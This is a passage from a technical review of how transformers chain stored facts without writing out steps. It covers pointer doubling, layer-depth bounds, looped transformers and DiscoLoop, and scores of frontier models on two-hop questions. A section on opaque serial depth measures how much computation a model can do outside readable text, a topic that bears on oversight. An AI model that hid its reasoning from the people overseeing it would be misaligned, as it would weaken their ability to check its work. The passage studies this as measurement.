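This takes the model up five levels. To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of an attention head with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the corresponding level. The error hardly changed for the first four heads. For the last two, it stayed nearly the same only when the goal was fewer than five levels away, so these heads must do something else on longer paths.

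For longer paths, the model uses positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. At several of these, it climbs the tree from other nodes, apparently chosen at random, before it has read the goal. In the last two or three layers, it joins these partial paths to the path from the goal. Unlike pointer doubling, this doesn't guarantee that the partial paths it needs will be available. When they are missing, another mechanism makes a wrong turn less likely by favouring children of the current node and disfavouring leaves other than the goal.

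The analysis covers one model and one ordering of the connections, but it shows that ordinary training can produce a search that advances more than one step per layer.

### Why doubling is hard with facts in the weights

To answer "Who is the sister of the boss of the wife of Barack?", the model first looks up Barack's wife, Michelle. To save a layer, another position would already have to be looking up the sister of Michelle's boss. The position of "Michelle" could do this if the prompt contained the sentence "Michelle's boss is Ann". When that fact is stored in the weights instead, no token in the question stands for Michelle, so no position can start from her name. The model that searched trees could start from nodes other than the goal because the prompt listed them.

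To combine the relations before it has identified the person, as in the construction by Liu and colleagues, a model would need a table that lists, for every possible wife, her boss's sister. Pointer doubling spreads such a table over many positions in the prompt, with one entry at each. Without those positions, the whole table would have to fit in a few hidden states. A model could also memorize a common combination, such as "mother-in-law", as a single relation, but this only helps with combinations it was trained on.

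This is an argument about what is practical for a model, and nobody has turned it into a general proof. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove a narrower result. For some sets of relations, a model that answers every k-hop question needs at least this many layers:

L ≥ k / (8 p d H)

d is the width of the hidden state, and p and H are again the precision and the number of heads. In these questions, the relations come before the person, so the model processes the relations without information about whom the question concerns. The last few positions can get information about the relations only through the attention heads. The number of different functions that k relations can form may grow exponentially with k, so the heads have to deliver an amount of information proportional to k.

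The proof assumes that the person named in the question does not affect which positions the model attends to. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way that attention dependent on the person would help. But pointer doubling needs this kind of attention, since each result determines where the model reads next. The assumption therefore excludes the main alternative to a step-by-step lookup. It is an open question whether the bound holds without this assumption.

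The bound is also very loose. For the smallest GPT-2 model, with 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. A separate argument shows that no fixed depth is enough for chains of every length if the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but it doesn't establish how fast the depth has to grow.

### Data and layers needed for each hop

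To find out what models need in practice, Yao and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about invented people. The training data contained all the individual facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and a sample of questions with two, three or four hops. The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that let a model answer more than 80% of test questions correctly, where the test used new combinations of facts. The shares are calculated from the number of possible questions in each world.

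| Hops | 500 people, 20 relations | Share of possible questions | 250 people, 10 relations | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 4,000 | 80% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 20,000 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 80,000 | 16% |

In the larger world, the models needed to see ten times as many questions for each additional hop. The number of possible questions grew faster, by a factor of 20 per hop, so the share they needed to see shrank with each hop. The figures for two hops may be too high, because the researchers did not try fewer questions.

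Most of the data requirement comes from the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, a model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, the number that had been enough for two-hop questions. In the smaller world, GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters needed the same amounts of data as the smallest one.

Training a model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop questions cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from two million to 100,000. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped much less. The model learned the first lookups in its lower layers and then built the later ones on top of them.

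Training on shorter chains alone does not seem to be enough for a model to follow longer ones. Karmim and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on two-hop statements, and it answered 54% of two-hop questions correctly but only 1% of three-hop questions about the same people.

Yao and colleagues also examined how the 12-layer model answered four-hop questions. They replaced hidden states at the last token with states from another question that differed in one entity in the chain. Changing the first entity had the largest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Changing the third and fourth mattered in higher layers. Probes could read all four entities only at the last token before the answer, which fits the argument that no other position can look ahead.

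Shallower models did worse on longer chains. These results are for the smaller world, with the amounts of data that had been enough for 12 layers:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

To exceed 90%, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three and five for four. The formula for k-hop induction would give three, three and four. The results therefore look more like one extra layer per hop than like a doubling of hops with each extra layer, but they differ from the formula by at most one layer, and Yao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. Chains of 8 or 16 hops would clearly separate the two possibilities, but such models would be very expensive to train if the need for data keeps growing at this rate.

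### Do pretrained models use more layers for harder questions?

If pretrained models also work through chains layer by layer, longer chains should involve higher layers. Csordás and colleagues, who found no sign of this in Llama 3.1, skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. From these effects, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

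score = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l. The score did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE questions or the difficulty of mathematics problems, in tests that used 20 examples for each level.

The score could easily miss a second lookup because it counts only effects on later tokens. In the chains that earlier studies traced, the second lookup often happens at the last token of the question and produces the answer there, so it need not affect any later token.

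Two other experiments by Csordás and colleagues avoid this problem. In arithmetic problems, they erased the information at one token after a given layer to find the last layer at which the model needed it. The model needed all the numbers in a calculation up to about its middle layers, and it did not need the numbers for later steps in higher layers than the rest. They also predicted the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread similar work over more layers.

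The architecture does not seem to be the main cause. When Csordás and colleagues trained smaller transformers only on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use higher layers, at least in the four examples they examined. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly failed to produce this pattern. Organizing layers this way may do little to help a model predict ordinary text.

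Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. By their main measure, models of all sizes usually switch from building new features to refining existing ones about 60% to 75% of the way through their layers. The switch did not come consistently later as tasks got harder, from simple sentence completion to school mathematics and competition problems, and it came no later in models trained to write long chains of thought.

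Some of the measures are unstable. One placed the transition in the smallest chain-of-thought model at layer 20 for sentence completion, layer 1 for school mathematics and layer 24 for competition problems. A harder problem also doesn't necessarily make each token harder to produce, because a model that writes out its solution can handle a competition problem by taking more steps, with about the same amount of work in each.

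Studies of individual answers do find that some emerge at later layers than others. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested pretrained models on inferring how two people in a short story about a family are related. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers began to emerge several layers earlier for easier questions than for those requiring longer chains of relations. Smaller models showed little difference. The facts were in the prompt, so the result does not show that the same models would use more layers for longer chains of facts stored in their weights.

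In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Early layers tended to predict very common words, and later layers replaced most of these guesses. Predictions of articles, prepositions and punctuation settled in earlier layers than those of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question had several tokens, as in "New York City", the first token took more layers to settle than the rest. On multiple-choice questions, the models narrowed their predictions to the valid options by about the middle layer and chose among them in the upper half.

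These results are consistent with each other if the depth a model uses varies from token to token, because an average over a whole answer would hide that variation. But Gupta and colleagues did not vary the number of hops, so their findings cannot show that a pretrained model uses more layers for each additional hop.

### The longest computation without written text

A model's depth limits how much step-by-step work it can do without writing anything down, even if it rarely uses its full depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this limit opaque serial depth. They break the model's computation into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as addition, and count the operations on the longest path between two points that a human can interpret. In an ordinary language model, these points are the written tokens.

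Operations that can run in parallel add little to the count. For example, adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because the additions can be done in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand upper bounds of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, each at the longest prompt the model supports. The true depth could be lower, since another way of computing the same output might need fewer chained steps.

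Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers, counting operations somewhat differently:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the length of the text. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width raises it by only about 5%. Among open models that reason in written text, the researchers found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly over the years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

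The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) covers a model that revises a whole block of text in several rounds. Its depth is about 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if a human can interpret the intermediate versions, and 28.6 times if not. Sheffield and colleagues want to settle such cases before training, so their definition depends on how a model learned to produce its text, not on whether the text is still readable. A chain of thought that became garbled during training therefore still counts as interpretable.

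Opaque serial depth counts elementary operations, which do not translate directly into hops, since a single lookup can take one layer in a small trained model and several in a pretrained one. When the facts are in the prompt, a model may also cover more hops than it has layers, as the six-layer transformers did on 16-hop induction. A low serial depth therefore rules out long computations that have to run in sequence, but the model may still complete some chains that look long to a human reader.

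## Sharing and looping layers

If the upper layers of a transformer used the weights of the lower ones, a single copy of each fact would be enough for both hops of a chain. Wang and colleagues tested this on their two-hop task, with 12.6 training chains per fact. They kept the model eight layers deep but made the last four layers share the weights of the first four. This model learned to answer chains of OOD facts, but much more slowly than chains of ID facts.

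A looped transformer extends the same idea by applying one block of layers several times within a forward pass, which makes every stored fact available at every hop. But each loop must also be able to use the previous loop's result as input, and experimental results differ on how well models learn to do this.

### One question through two loops

A looped transformer follows a simple recurrence:

H(k+1) = f(H(k))

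H(0) contains the input vectors of all the tokens, f is the block of layers, and H(k) contains the hidden states after k loops. The output layer computes the answer from the hidden states after the final loop. Four layers applied twice need as much computation as eight ordinary layers but have half as many weights.

Ideally, a model with two loops answers the question about the birth year of Barack's wife as follows:

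| | Position of h | Position of r1 | Position of r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Barack | wife | birth year |
| After loop 1 | | Michelle | birth year |
| After loop 2 | | | 1964 |

In the first loop, the block looks up Barack's wife at the position of "wife". In the second loop, it copies the result to the position of "birth year", where the same layers look up Michelle's birth year. Because these layers can already answer the single question "Michelle, birth year", the second lookup should work even if that fact never appeared in a training chain.

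When a question chains facts together, the second loop receives a bridge entity and has to look up another fact. When the question asks for only one fact, the answer may be ready after the first loop, and the second loop has to leave it unchanged.

### Combining facts learned alone

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on as many facts and chains as Wang and colleagues had used in their main run. The model learned to answer OOD chains with two, four or eight loops, but never with one loop, which makes it an ordinary four-layer transformer. Two loops took about 7,000 passes through the training data and four loops about 2,000. Training with more loops also took fewer hours to reach this point, even though each pass required more computation.

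An ordinary eight-layer model does as much computation as two loops of the four-layer block. It still failed on out-of-distribution chains no matter how long the researchers trained it, so extra depth does not explain the difference.

The looped models learned in three stages. They first memorized the training chains, and at this stage the logit lens could not reliably find the bridge. The bridge then became readable, and accuracy rose on new chains of ID facts. The models began to answer OOD chains only when this accuracy was nearly perfect.

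Kohli and colleagues also found a second possible reason why the ordinary model failed. On OOD chains, the bridge became readable only from about layer 7, whereas Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5. When the bridge appears this late, almost no layers remain for the second lookup, even if those layers contain the fact. Looping also solves this problem, because the whole block runs again after the bridge has appeared.

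### Longer chains and more loops

The number of loops can change after training, so a model might answer longer chains than it was trained on if it runs more loops. Kohli and colleagues tested this in a smaller world with 200 entities and 10 relations. They started with two-hop chains and added the next length whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on new chains of the current length. The experiment used only ID facts, so it tested longer chains separately from OOD facts.

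With six loops, the model learned chains of up to 13 hops, and with eight loops, up to 16. Eight loops of four layers amount to 32 layers, or two per hop. None of the models did well on longer chains when run for the same number of loops as in training. Running more loops extended the range to 17 hops for the six-loop model and 24 for the eight-loop model, but this worked only for models trained with more than four loops.

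Part of that difference arose because the eight-loop model had trained on longer chains. When the researchers trained all models on chains of up to 12 hops, the six-loop model reached 14 hops and the eight-loop model reached 19. A model trained with a random number of loops between two and eight also reached 19. When the researchers let it train on longer chains, it learned more hops than any model with a fixed number of loops.

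The model with varying loops needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but comparatively few more to reach 19. It had 15,000 training examples for each length. In the experiments of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, ordinary transformers trained on all lengths together needed four to ten times as many examples for each additional hop. The comparison is imperfect, because the two experiments used different worlds and training on short chains first also helped the ordinary models. Still, a looped model has an advantage because it can reuse the first lookup for every later hop instead of learning each one separately. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same depth and could not go beyond the lengths they were trained on.

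An earlier version of the experiment seemed to give far better results. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. When Kohli and colleagues patched the hidden states in a 60-hop example, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In the original random world, these relations could nearly determine the final entity, regardless of where the chain began. The researchers therefore rebuilt the world so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one. The starting point then always affects the answer, so the model has to follow the whole chain.

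Running too many loops makes the answers worse. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the score of the right answer exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Training with a varying number of loops slowed the decline. On chains longer than those it was trained on, the model trained this way stopped improving after 15 loops.

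A model therefore needs a rule for when to stop. One existing rule ends the computation when the predicted probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. In these experiments it often stopped too early, while the probability was still spread over several answers. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring the prediction to have low entropy, meaning that the model is confident. With both requirements, the model used more loops for longer chains.

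### Why extra loops can help and then harm

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, prove that a similar rise and fall occurs in a simplified model. The input describes a network of N points, and the model has to decide which pairs are connected by some path. The looped block has attention without the usual softmax and no MLP. After t loops, its state is:

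H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

P describes the direct connections in the input, and multiplying it by itself spreads this information along paths. Each loop triples the number of spreading steps. E is a matrix that has the same value for every pair of points, and training determines the number γ.

If γ is slightly below 1, a model that runs too few loops misses distant connections because information has not spread far enough. If it runs too many, the power of γ approaches zero and the state approaches E, so the model starts to predict connections that do not exist. In one experiment, a model trained with three loops on paths of four points solved paths of 16 points with six loops, but not with fewer or more.

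Training leaves γ below 1 when some of the training networks need more spreading than the training loops provide. If the model trains with K loops, the best value satisfies:

γ^((3^K − 1)/2) = κ / (κ + δ)

κ is one less than the average number of separate parts in a training network. δ measures the error that remains after K loops of perfect spreading. When δ is zero, γ is 1 and extra loops never do harm. A larger δ lowers γ, because suppressing the unfinished result reduces the training error.

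Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the training data, the guaranteed number of useful extra loops grows in proportion to H × 3^(K−H), where K is the number of loops used in training and H is the number required for the hardest training networks. Each training loop beyond H would thus roughly triple that guaranteed number. But more training loops can also make the solution harder to reach. From one starting point, models with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight barely improved.

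These guarantees do not cover facts stored in weights. The model receives the whole network as input, which is why its reach can triple with each loop, and it has no MLP to store facts in. The theory suggests one way a block tuned for a fixed number of loops can fail when run for longer, but nobody has shown that Kohli and colleagues' models fail for this reason.

### When the second loop cannot use the bridge

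In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results from plain looping. They built two worlds, each with its own 500 entities and 5,000 atomic facts, that shared the same 50 relations. The model trained on all the facts from both worlds, but its 10,000 training chains came only from the first. With two loops, it correctly answered 71.1% of new chains from the first world and 8.3% of chains from the second.

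The problem arose after the first lookup. After one loop, the model could answer every single-fact question, and the output layer assigned the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 in both worlds. But the hidden state was not much like the vector that represents the bridge at the model's input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second. The block had learned to look up facts from input vectors, but in the second loop it received this hidden state instead. Pretrained models with ordinary layers can also represent a bridge they infer differently from one they read.

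To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues changed the state at the position of r1 between the two loops, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × norm(e(b))

Here b is the token that the output layer ranks first for the old state, e(b) is its input vector, and "norm" rescales that vector. The procedure does not require knowing the right bridge in advance. With α at 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy approached 100% in both worlds. So the block could already perform nearly all the second lookups when given a clearer version of the bridge.

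DiscoLoop builds this step into the model. After every loop except the last, it adds a decoded version of each state to the state itself:

next input = h + a × norm(Φ(h)), with Φ(h) = Σ p(v) e(v)

For a hidden state h, p(v) is the probability that the output layer assigns to token v, and e(v) is that token's input vector. Φ(h) is the average of all input vectors, weighted by these probabilities. If the model is certain the token is Michelle, Φ(h) is the input vector for Michelle. The factor a is either fixed or learned separately for each position from the decoded content. Because the formula averages over tokens instead of picking one, ordinary training can adjust the whole model. The formula also keeps the original state, so information that doesn't correspond to any token can still pass to the next loop.

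The table compares DiscoLoop with a plain looped model and with an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. Most figures are approximate. For the three-hop results, all models were trained on a mixture of two-hop and three-hop chains.

| Test | Ordinary layers | Plain looping | DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, ID | under 20% | 71% | almost 100% |
| Two hops, OOD | 0% | 8% | almost 100% |
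| Three hops, OOD | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Two hops in English sentences, OOD | 0% | low | 95% |

The English questions came in two forms, such as "Finley's teacher's wife is" and "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" DiscoLoop did well on both, although the second form mentions the wife before the teacher, and the teacher has to be looked up first.

Fu and colleagues also tracked how the model stopped memorizing. Early in training, the first loop alone could answer all the training chains, so the model must have stored their answers directly. Later, the first loop lost this ability just as accuracy on new chains rose, because it now produced the bridge and the second loop produced the answer. The switch was earlier and sharper in DiscoLoop than in the plain looped model.

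### Why the two studies disagree

Fu and colleagues attribute their lower OOD result for plain looping to a harder test. Kohli and colleagues chose 5% of the facts in one world at random as OOD facts. Michelle's birth year might be an OOD fact, but she would still be the bridge in many training chains about her other attributes. Training on those chains teaches the model to produce a state for Michelle that the second loop can use. In Fu and colleagues' two-world test, no entity from the second world is a bridge during training, so the model doesn't learn to produce a usable state for any of them.

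This can't be the whole explanation, because plain looping also reached only 71.1% on ID chains, where the bridges come from the first world. The small number of training chains probably contributed too. Fu and colleagues used two per fact in the first world, while Kohli and colleagues used 7.2 per ID fact. With only two chains per fact, a model saves little storage by chaining facts instead of memorizing answers, and it gets fewer examples of each bridge. An experiment that varied the split and the number of chains independently could separate the two causes.

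### Adding facts to a trained model

A model that has truly learned to chain facts with shared layers should be able to use a new fact in either hop as soon as it learns that fact. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, tested this with shared-layer models that had already learned to answer OOD chains. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 new facts about familiar entities, along with 8,000 old facts and the chains that the old facts form.

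The models could use a new fact in the first hop almost at once, finding the bridge and completing the chain with an old fact. When the new fact came second, they still found the bridge but failed to give the answer. To use new facts in the second hop, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples of chains containing the new facts.

Missing copies cannot explain this failure, because every layer that could look up the fact is available in both hops. The mismatch that Fu and colleagues found may explain it. Fine-tuning teaches the new fact from the entity's clean input vector, and the lookup may not respond to the somewhat different state the entity has as a bridge. But the bridges here were familiar, and the models could use them to look up old facts, so a usable bridge state may have to be learned partly fact by fact. He and colleagues did not try inserting the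 clean vector, which would test this.

They also found that high accuracy on OOD chains does not guarantee the expected circuit. In one version, they added training chains in which OOD facts appeared only as the second hop. Accuracy on chains of two OOD facts later rose as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not show the bridge in the middle layers. The lens could have missed it, but fine-tuning also suggested that the circuit was absent. The model memorized new facts and could not combine them with old ones, even in the first hop.

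### Remedies that keep ordinary layers

Changing the training data can have some of the same effects without shared weights. The most direct method is to add more inferred facts, as Abramov and colleagues did for Wikipedia facts. They estimate that a model needs at least 3.6 inferred facts per atomic fact in a relation before it slowly learns to combine facts, and up to 18 to learn faster. These numbers are approximate and depend on the model.

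Real collections of facts often cannot reach such ratios on their own. If each entity has b facts on average, each fact leads to an entity from which about b further facts continue. For chains of n hops, the number of inferred facts per atomic fact is therefore limited to about:

b^(n−1)

In Wang and colleagues' world, b is 20, so each fact can start about 20 two-hop chains. In a collection with two facts per entity, each fact can start only about two. Adding facts raises the limit because they connect with existing ones. In an example from Abramov and colleagues, increasing the number of atomic facts from three to five raises the number of inferred facts from two to six.

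Adding training chains helps only with the facts those chains contain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ordinary layers, OOD accuracy on chains stayed at zero at every ratio they tried. By contrast, He and colleagues put each OOD fact from the test into training chains, in the position where the test would use it, but always combined it with an ID fact. Their shared-layer model then learned to answer chains of two OOD facts within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million without these examples, and it used the bridge in the same way. Enough training chains can thus replace much of the long training, but the facts are then no longer strictly OOD.

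The identity bridge of Lin and colleagues trains a model to repeat each bridge entity and requires no training chains. In their experiments, every question had the same second relation, so the model never had to choose between several facts about the bridge. Venuto and Venuto tried a version of the method in a world where all 20 relations could appear in either hop. Without training chains, accuracy stayed at zero on both ID and OOD questions. Identity examples are therefore not always enough. Models with shared layers can also combine OOD facts without identity examples if they train on chains of other facts.

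Lin and colleagues suggest that pretraining already provides something like an identity bridge, because language models learn to repeat words from their prompts. This may be one reason pretrained models can use well-known entities as bridges more easily than newly invented ones. But pretraining does not ensure a usable bridge after fine-tuning on a new fact, as the Latvia example showed.

Venuto and Venuto had more success by training on single facts in their shifted format together with chains of ID facts. But in the full-size world, leaving some OOD facts out of the shifted format prevented any improvement on OOD chains within their training time. The method has worked only on two-hop chains of artificial tokens. Longer chains would probably need another shifted copy of each fact for each added position, whereas a looped model can in principle use one copy of each fact for all positions.

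### The costs of looping

A looped model has fewer weights than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation, so it has less room for facts. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) found that a block of k layers looped L times nearly matched an ordinary model with k × L layers on addition, multi-hop induction and mathematics problems, and did much better than k layers used once. But in their language-model experiments, which used 250 billion tokens of text, looped models were worse than ordinary models of the same depth at memorizing facts and predicting text, according to a summary by Kohli and colleagues.

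The loss may be smaller for facts that a model has to chain. Suppose that an eight-layer model and a four-layer block looped twice can store the same amount per weight. The looped model then has room for about half as many facts. But the ordinary model has to store a fact twice if either hop may need it, so both models can hold about the same number of these facts. By this rough count, looping reduces capacity mainly for facts that the model uses only on their own. General text contains many such facts, which is consistent with the weaker memorization of looped language models.

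Saunshi and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps separate weights for each layer but penalizes certain layers during training if their weights differ too much. The layers can then become similar enough to support reasoning while still storing different facts.

Looped models can also be difficult to train. Kohli and colleagues had to initialize each sublayer so that it left its input unchanged at the start of training. With standard random initialization, some of five runs of the same five-loop model could answer longer chains when given more loops, and others could not. In three of the five runs, accuracy fell when the model ran for too long.

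More loops let a model do more reasoning without producing text that people can inspect. Running a block eight times allows about eight times as many serial steps between written tokens as running it once. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can simulate as many steps of a chain of thought as it has loops. A model with many loops could therefore do internally the reasoning that an ordinary model of the same size has to write out.

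### Looped language models

Fu and colleagues tested DiscoLoop on ordinary text by training three looped models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages and mathematics. Each applied its 24 layers four times. The plain looped model averaged 49.3% on seven standard benchmarks and DiscoLoop 50.5%. A third design, PonderLM, passes only decoded vectors from loop to loop and scored 49.8%. The improvement is small, and the benchmarks test general knowledge, common sense and reading, so they don't isolate the ability to chain stored facts. The comparison did not include a model without loops.

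Kohli and colleagues report that large looped models, such as Ouro and the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn, often outperform even larger ordinary models on common benchmarks. It is less clear whether they do so by reasoning step by step across their loops. Kohli and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Huginn and found little evidence of latent reasoning. Also in 2025, Du and colleagues found that Huginn's hidden states followed measurably different paths when it reached correct answers than when it reached wrong ones. That difference could come from better reasoning or from easier questions.

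Looping may also work in models trained without it. Kohli and colleagues describe Program-of-Layers, a 2026 method by Li, Li and Zhou in which a small predictor selects which layers of a frozen pretrained model to skip or repeat for each input. The method improved accuracy on reasoning tasks, often while running fewer layers in total. Like back-patching, it lets some layers process a result again, but it selects the layers without using the correct answer.

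## How much multi-step recall current models manage without writing it out

Outsiders cannot inspect the strongest commercial models, so most evidence about their recall comes from their answers. In 2024, the best models could often combine two facts without writing anything down if the intermediate answer was a country, but hardly ever if it was a year. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% of two-hop questions in a test where the intermediate answer is often a number. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions with four or five hops. We cannot tell from these scores whether a model chained the facts, retrieved them in parallel or went straight to the answer.

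### Three ways to a right answer

Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could retrieve her birth year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. It could also produce the right answer because many of its training texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or because it outputs a country that comes up often. All three routes give the same answer, but only the first takes two lookups.

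The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the team that had scored the two hops separately in LLaMA 2. They found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to avoid this problem, but models are much worse at chaining facts they have just learned than facts from pretraining. Testing how well models chain facts from pretraining therefore requires real facts that rarely appear together.

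### Questions without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues' dataset, SOCRATES, contains 7,232 such questions. They started from Wikidata and looked for pairs of facts that are each well known but that people have little reason to combine in writing. They left out chains from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, because people often mention a novel and its author together. They also left out cases where the bridge can be guessed from the name, such as the country of the University of Washington, and cases where another common relation leads to the same answer. The last rule excludes the Johansson question, because the United States is also her country of birth.

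This left about 100,000 questions. The researchers then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and deleted every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. About 7% remained. Most developers do not publish their training data, so these documents only approximate what a model was trained on, and it may have seen some of the remaining pairs together. To check for this, the researchers extended the search to the whole web through Google, and the strong results for certain types of question persisted.

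They scored each model only on questions where it knew both single facts:

composability = two-hop questions answered correctly / two-hop questions whose single facts the model knows

The evaluation excluded answers in which the model first wrote out the bridge, the intermediate entity that links the two facts. It also excluded questions the model might answer without considering the starting entity. Across 41 models from nine families, the best reached about 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. Larger models and models that knew more of the single facts did slightly better. When models could write out their steps, they did much better on every type of bridge, and the advantage of larger models was greater.

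The high score comes from a small set of questions, many of them alike. Only 166 of the 7,232 questions have a country as the bridge, and 101 of those ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. A university's name can hint at its country without containing it, which would make the first hop easy. Years are the bridge in 6,975 questions, so an average over the whole dataset would mostly measure how well models chain facts through years.

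It is not clear why years are so much harder. Yang and colleagues point to Peng and colleagues' proof that a single attention layer has more trouble when a relation has more possible values. But most of the year questions are about Nobel Prizes, which began in 1901, so there are hardly more possible years than countries. Training data could also matter. Ye and colleagues' small models could use a fact as a second hop only after training on examples that used it that way, and ordinary text may contain more such examples for facts about France than for facts about 1937.

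### Chains that pass through numbers

A later test of natural facts makes shortcuts unlikely by linking unrelated subjects. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The answer is radon, element 86, because Tesla died at 86, but text would rarely mention his death and radon together.

Most questions begin with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's seats in the US House of Representatives. The number then identifies an element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in a certain year. Questions can add a further hop, such as the state's motto or the winner's birthday. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

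The models had to answer immediately. In one version of the test, the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens, which carry no information.

| | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did clearly better than chance on four hops. Newer models were not always better, since Opus 4 outscored Opus 4.5.

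GPT-4's score is similar to those of the best 2024 models on SOCRATES questions about years. Gemini 3 Pro's score is far higher, even though many of its chains also pass through a number. The two tests use different questions and prompts. SOCRATES also leaves out questions whose individual facts the model does not know, but this raises SOCRATES scores, so it cannot explain why Gemini did better. Gemini probably did better because it is more able to chain facts.

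Gemini's figures are somewhat less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's written reasoning. The test started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the interface did not return.

Filler tokens help even though they add no layers and so leave the longest possible sequence of lookups about the same. The model must already have had enough layers for the computation it used on questions it answered correctly only with filler. The extra positions may have given it more places to attempt a lookup with access to the whole question. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Every position in the second copy, unlike most positions in the first, can attend to the complete question.

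### Two lookups side by side, and one more after them

The same series of tests included questions that need two independent facts, such as the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. In a harder version, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. It can look up the two facts in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
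|---|---|---|
| Sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Element whose atomic number is such a sum | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 got these scores with the question repeated, and Gemini got them with filler tokens. The harder version uses the same kinds of fact except atomic numbers. Those were about as easy as the rest, so the choice of facts explains little of the drop. The models could evidently retrieve two facts and add them, but they often failed when they had to use the sum to look up another fact. Small transformers show the same contrast between comparisons and chains. The models also did better on sums of several facts than on chains with the same number of lookups, although the difference was smaller than the test's designer had expected.

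Multi-hop questions were much easier for Opus 4.5 when the prompt contained the facts. When the prompt gave a table of every possible fact for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the question, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. It can therefore carry out several dependent steps in one pass, so its trouble with the original questions must come largely from retrieving the facts from its weights at the right moment.

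### GPT-6 Astra

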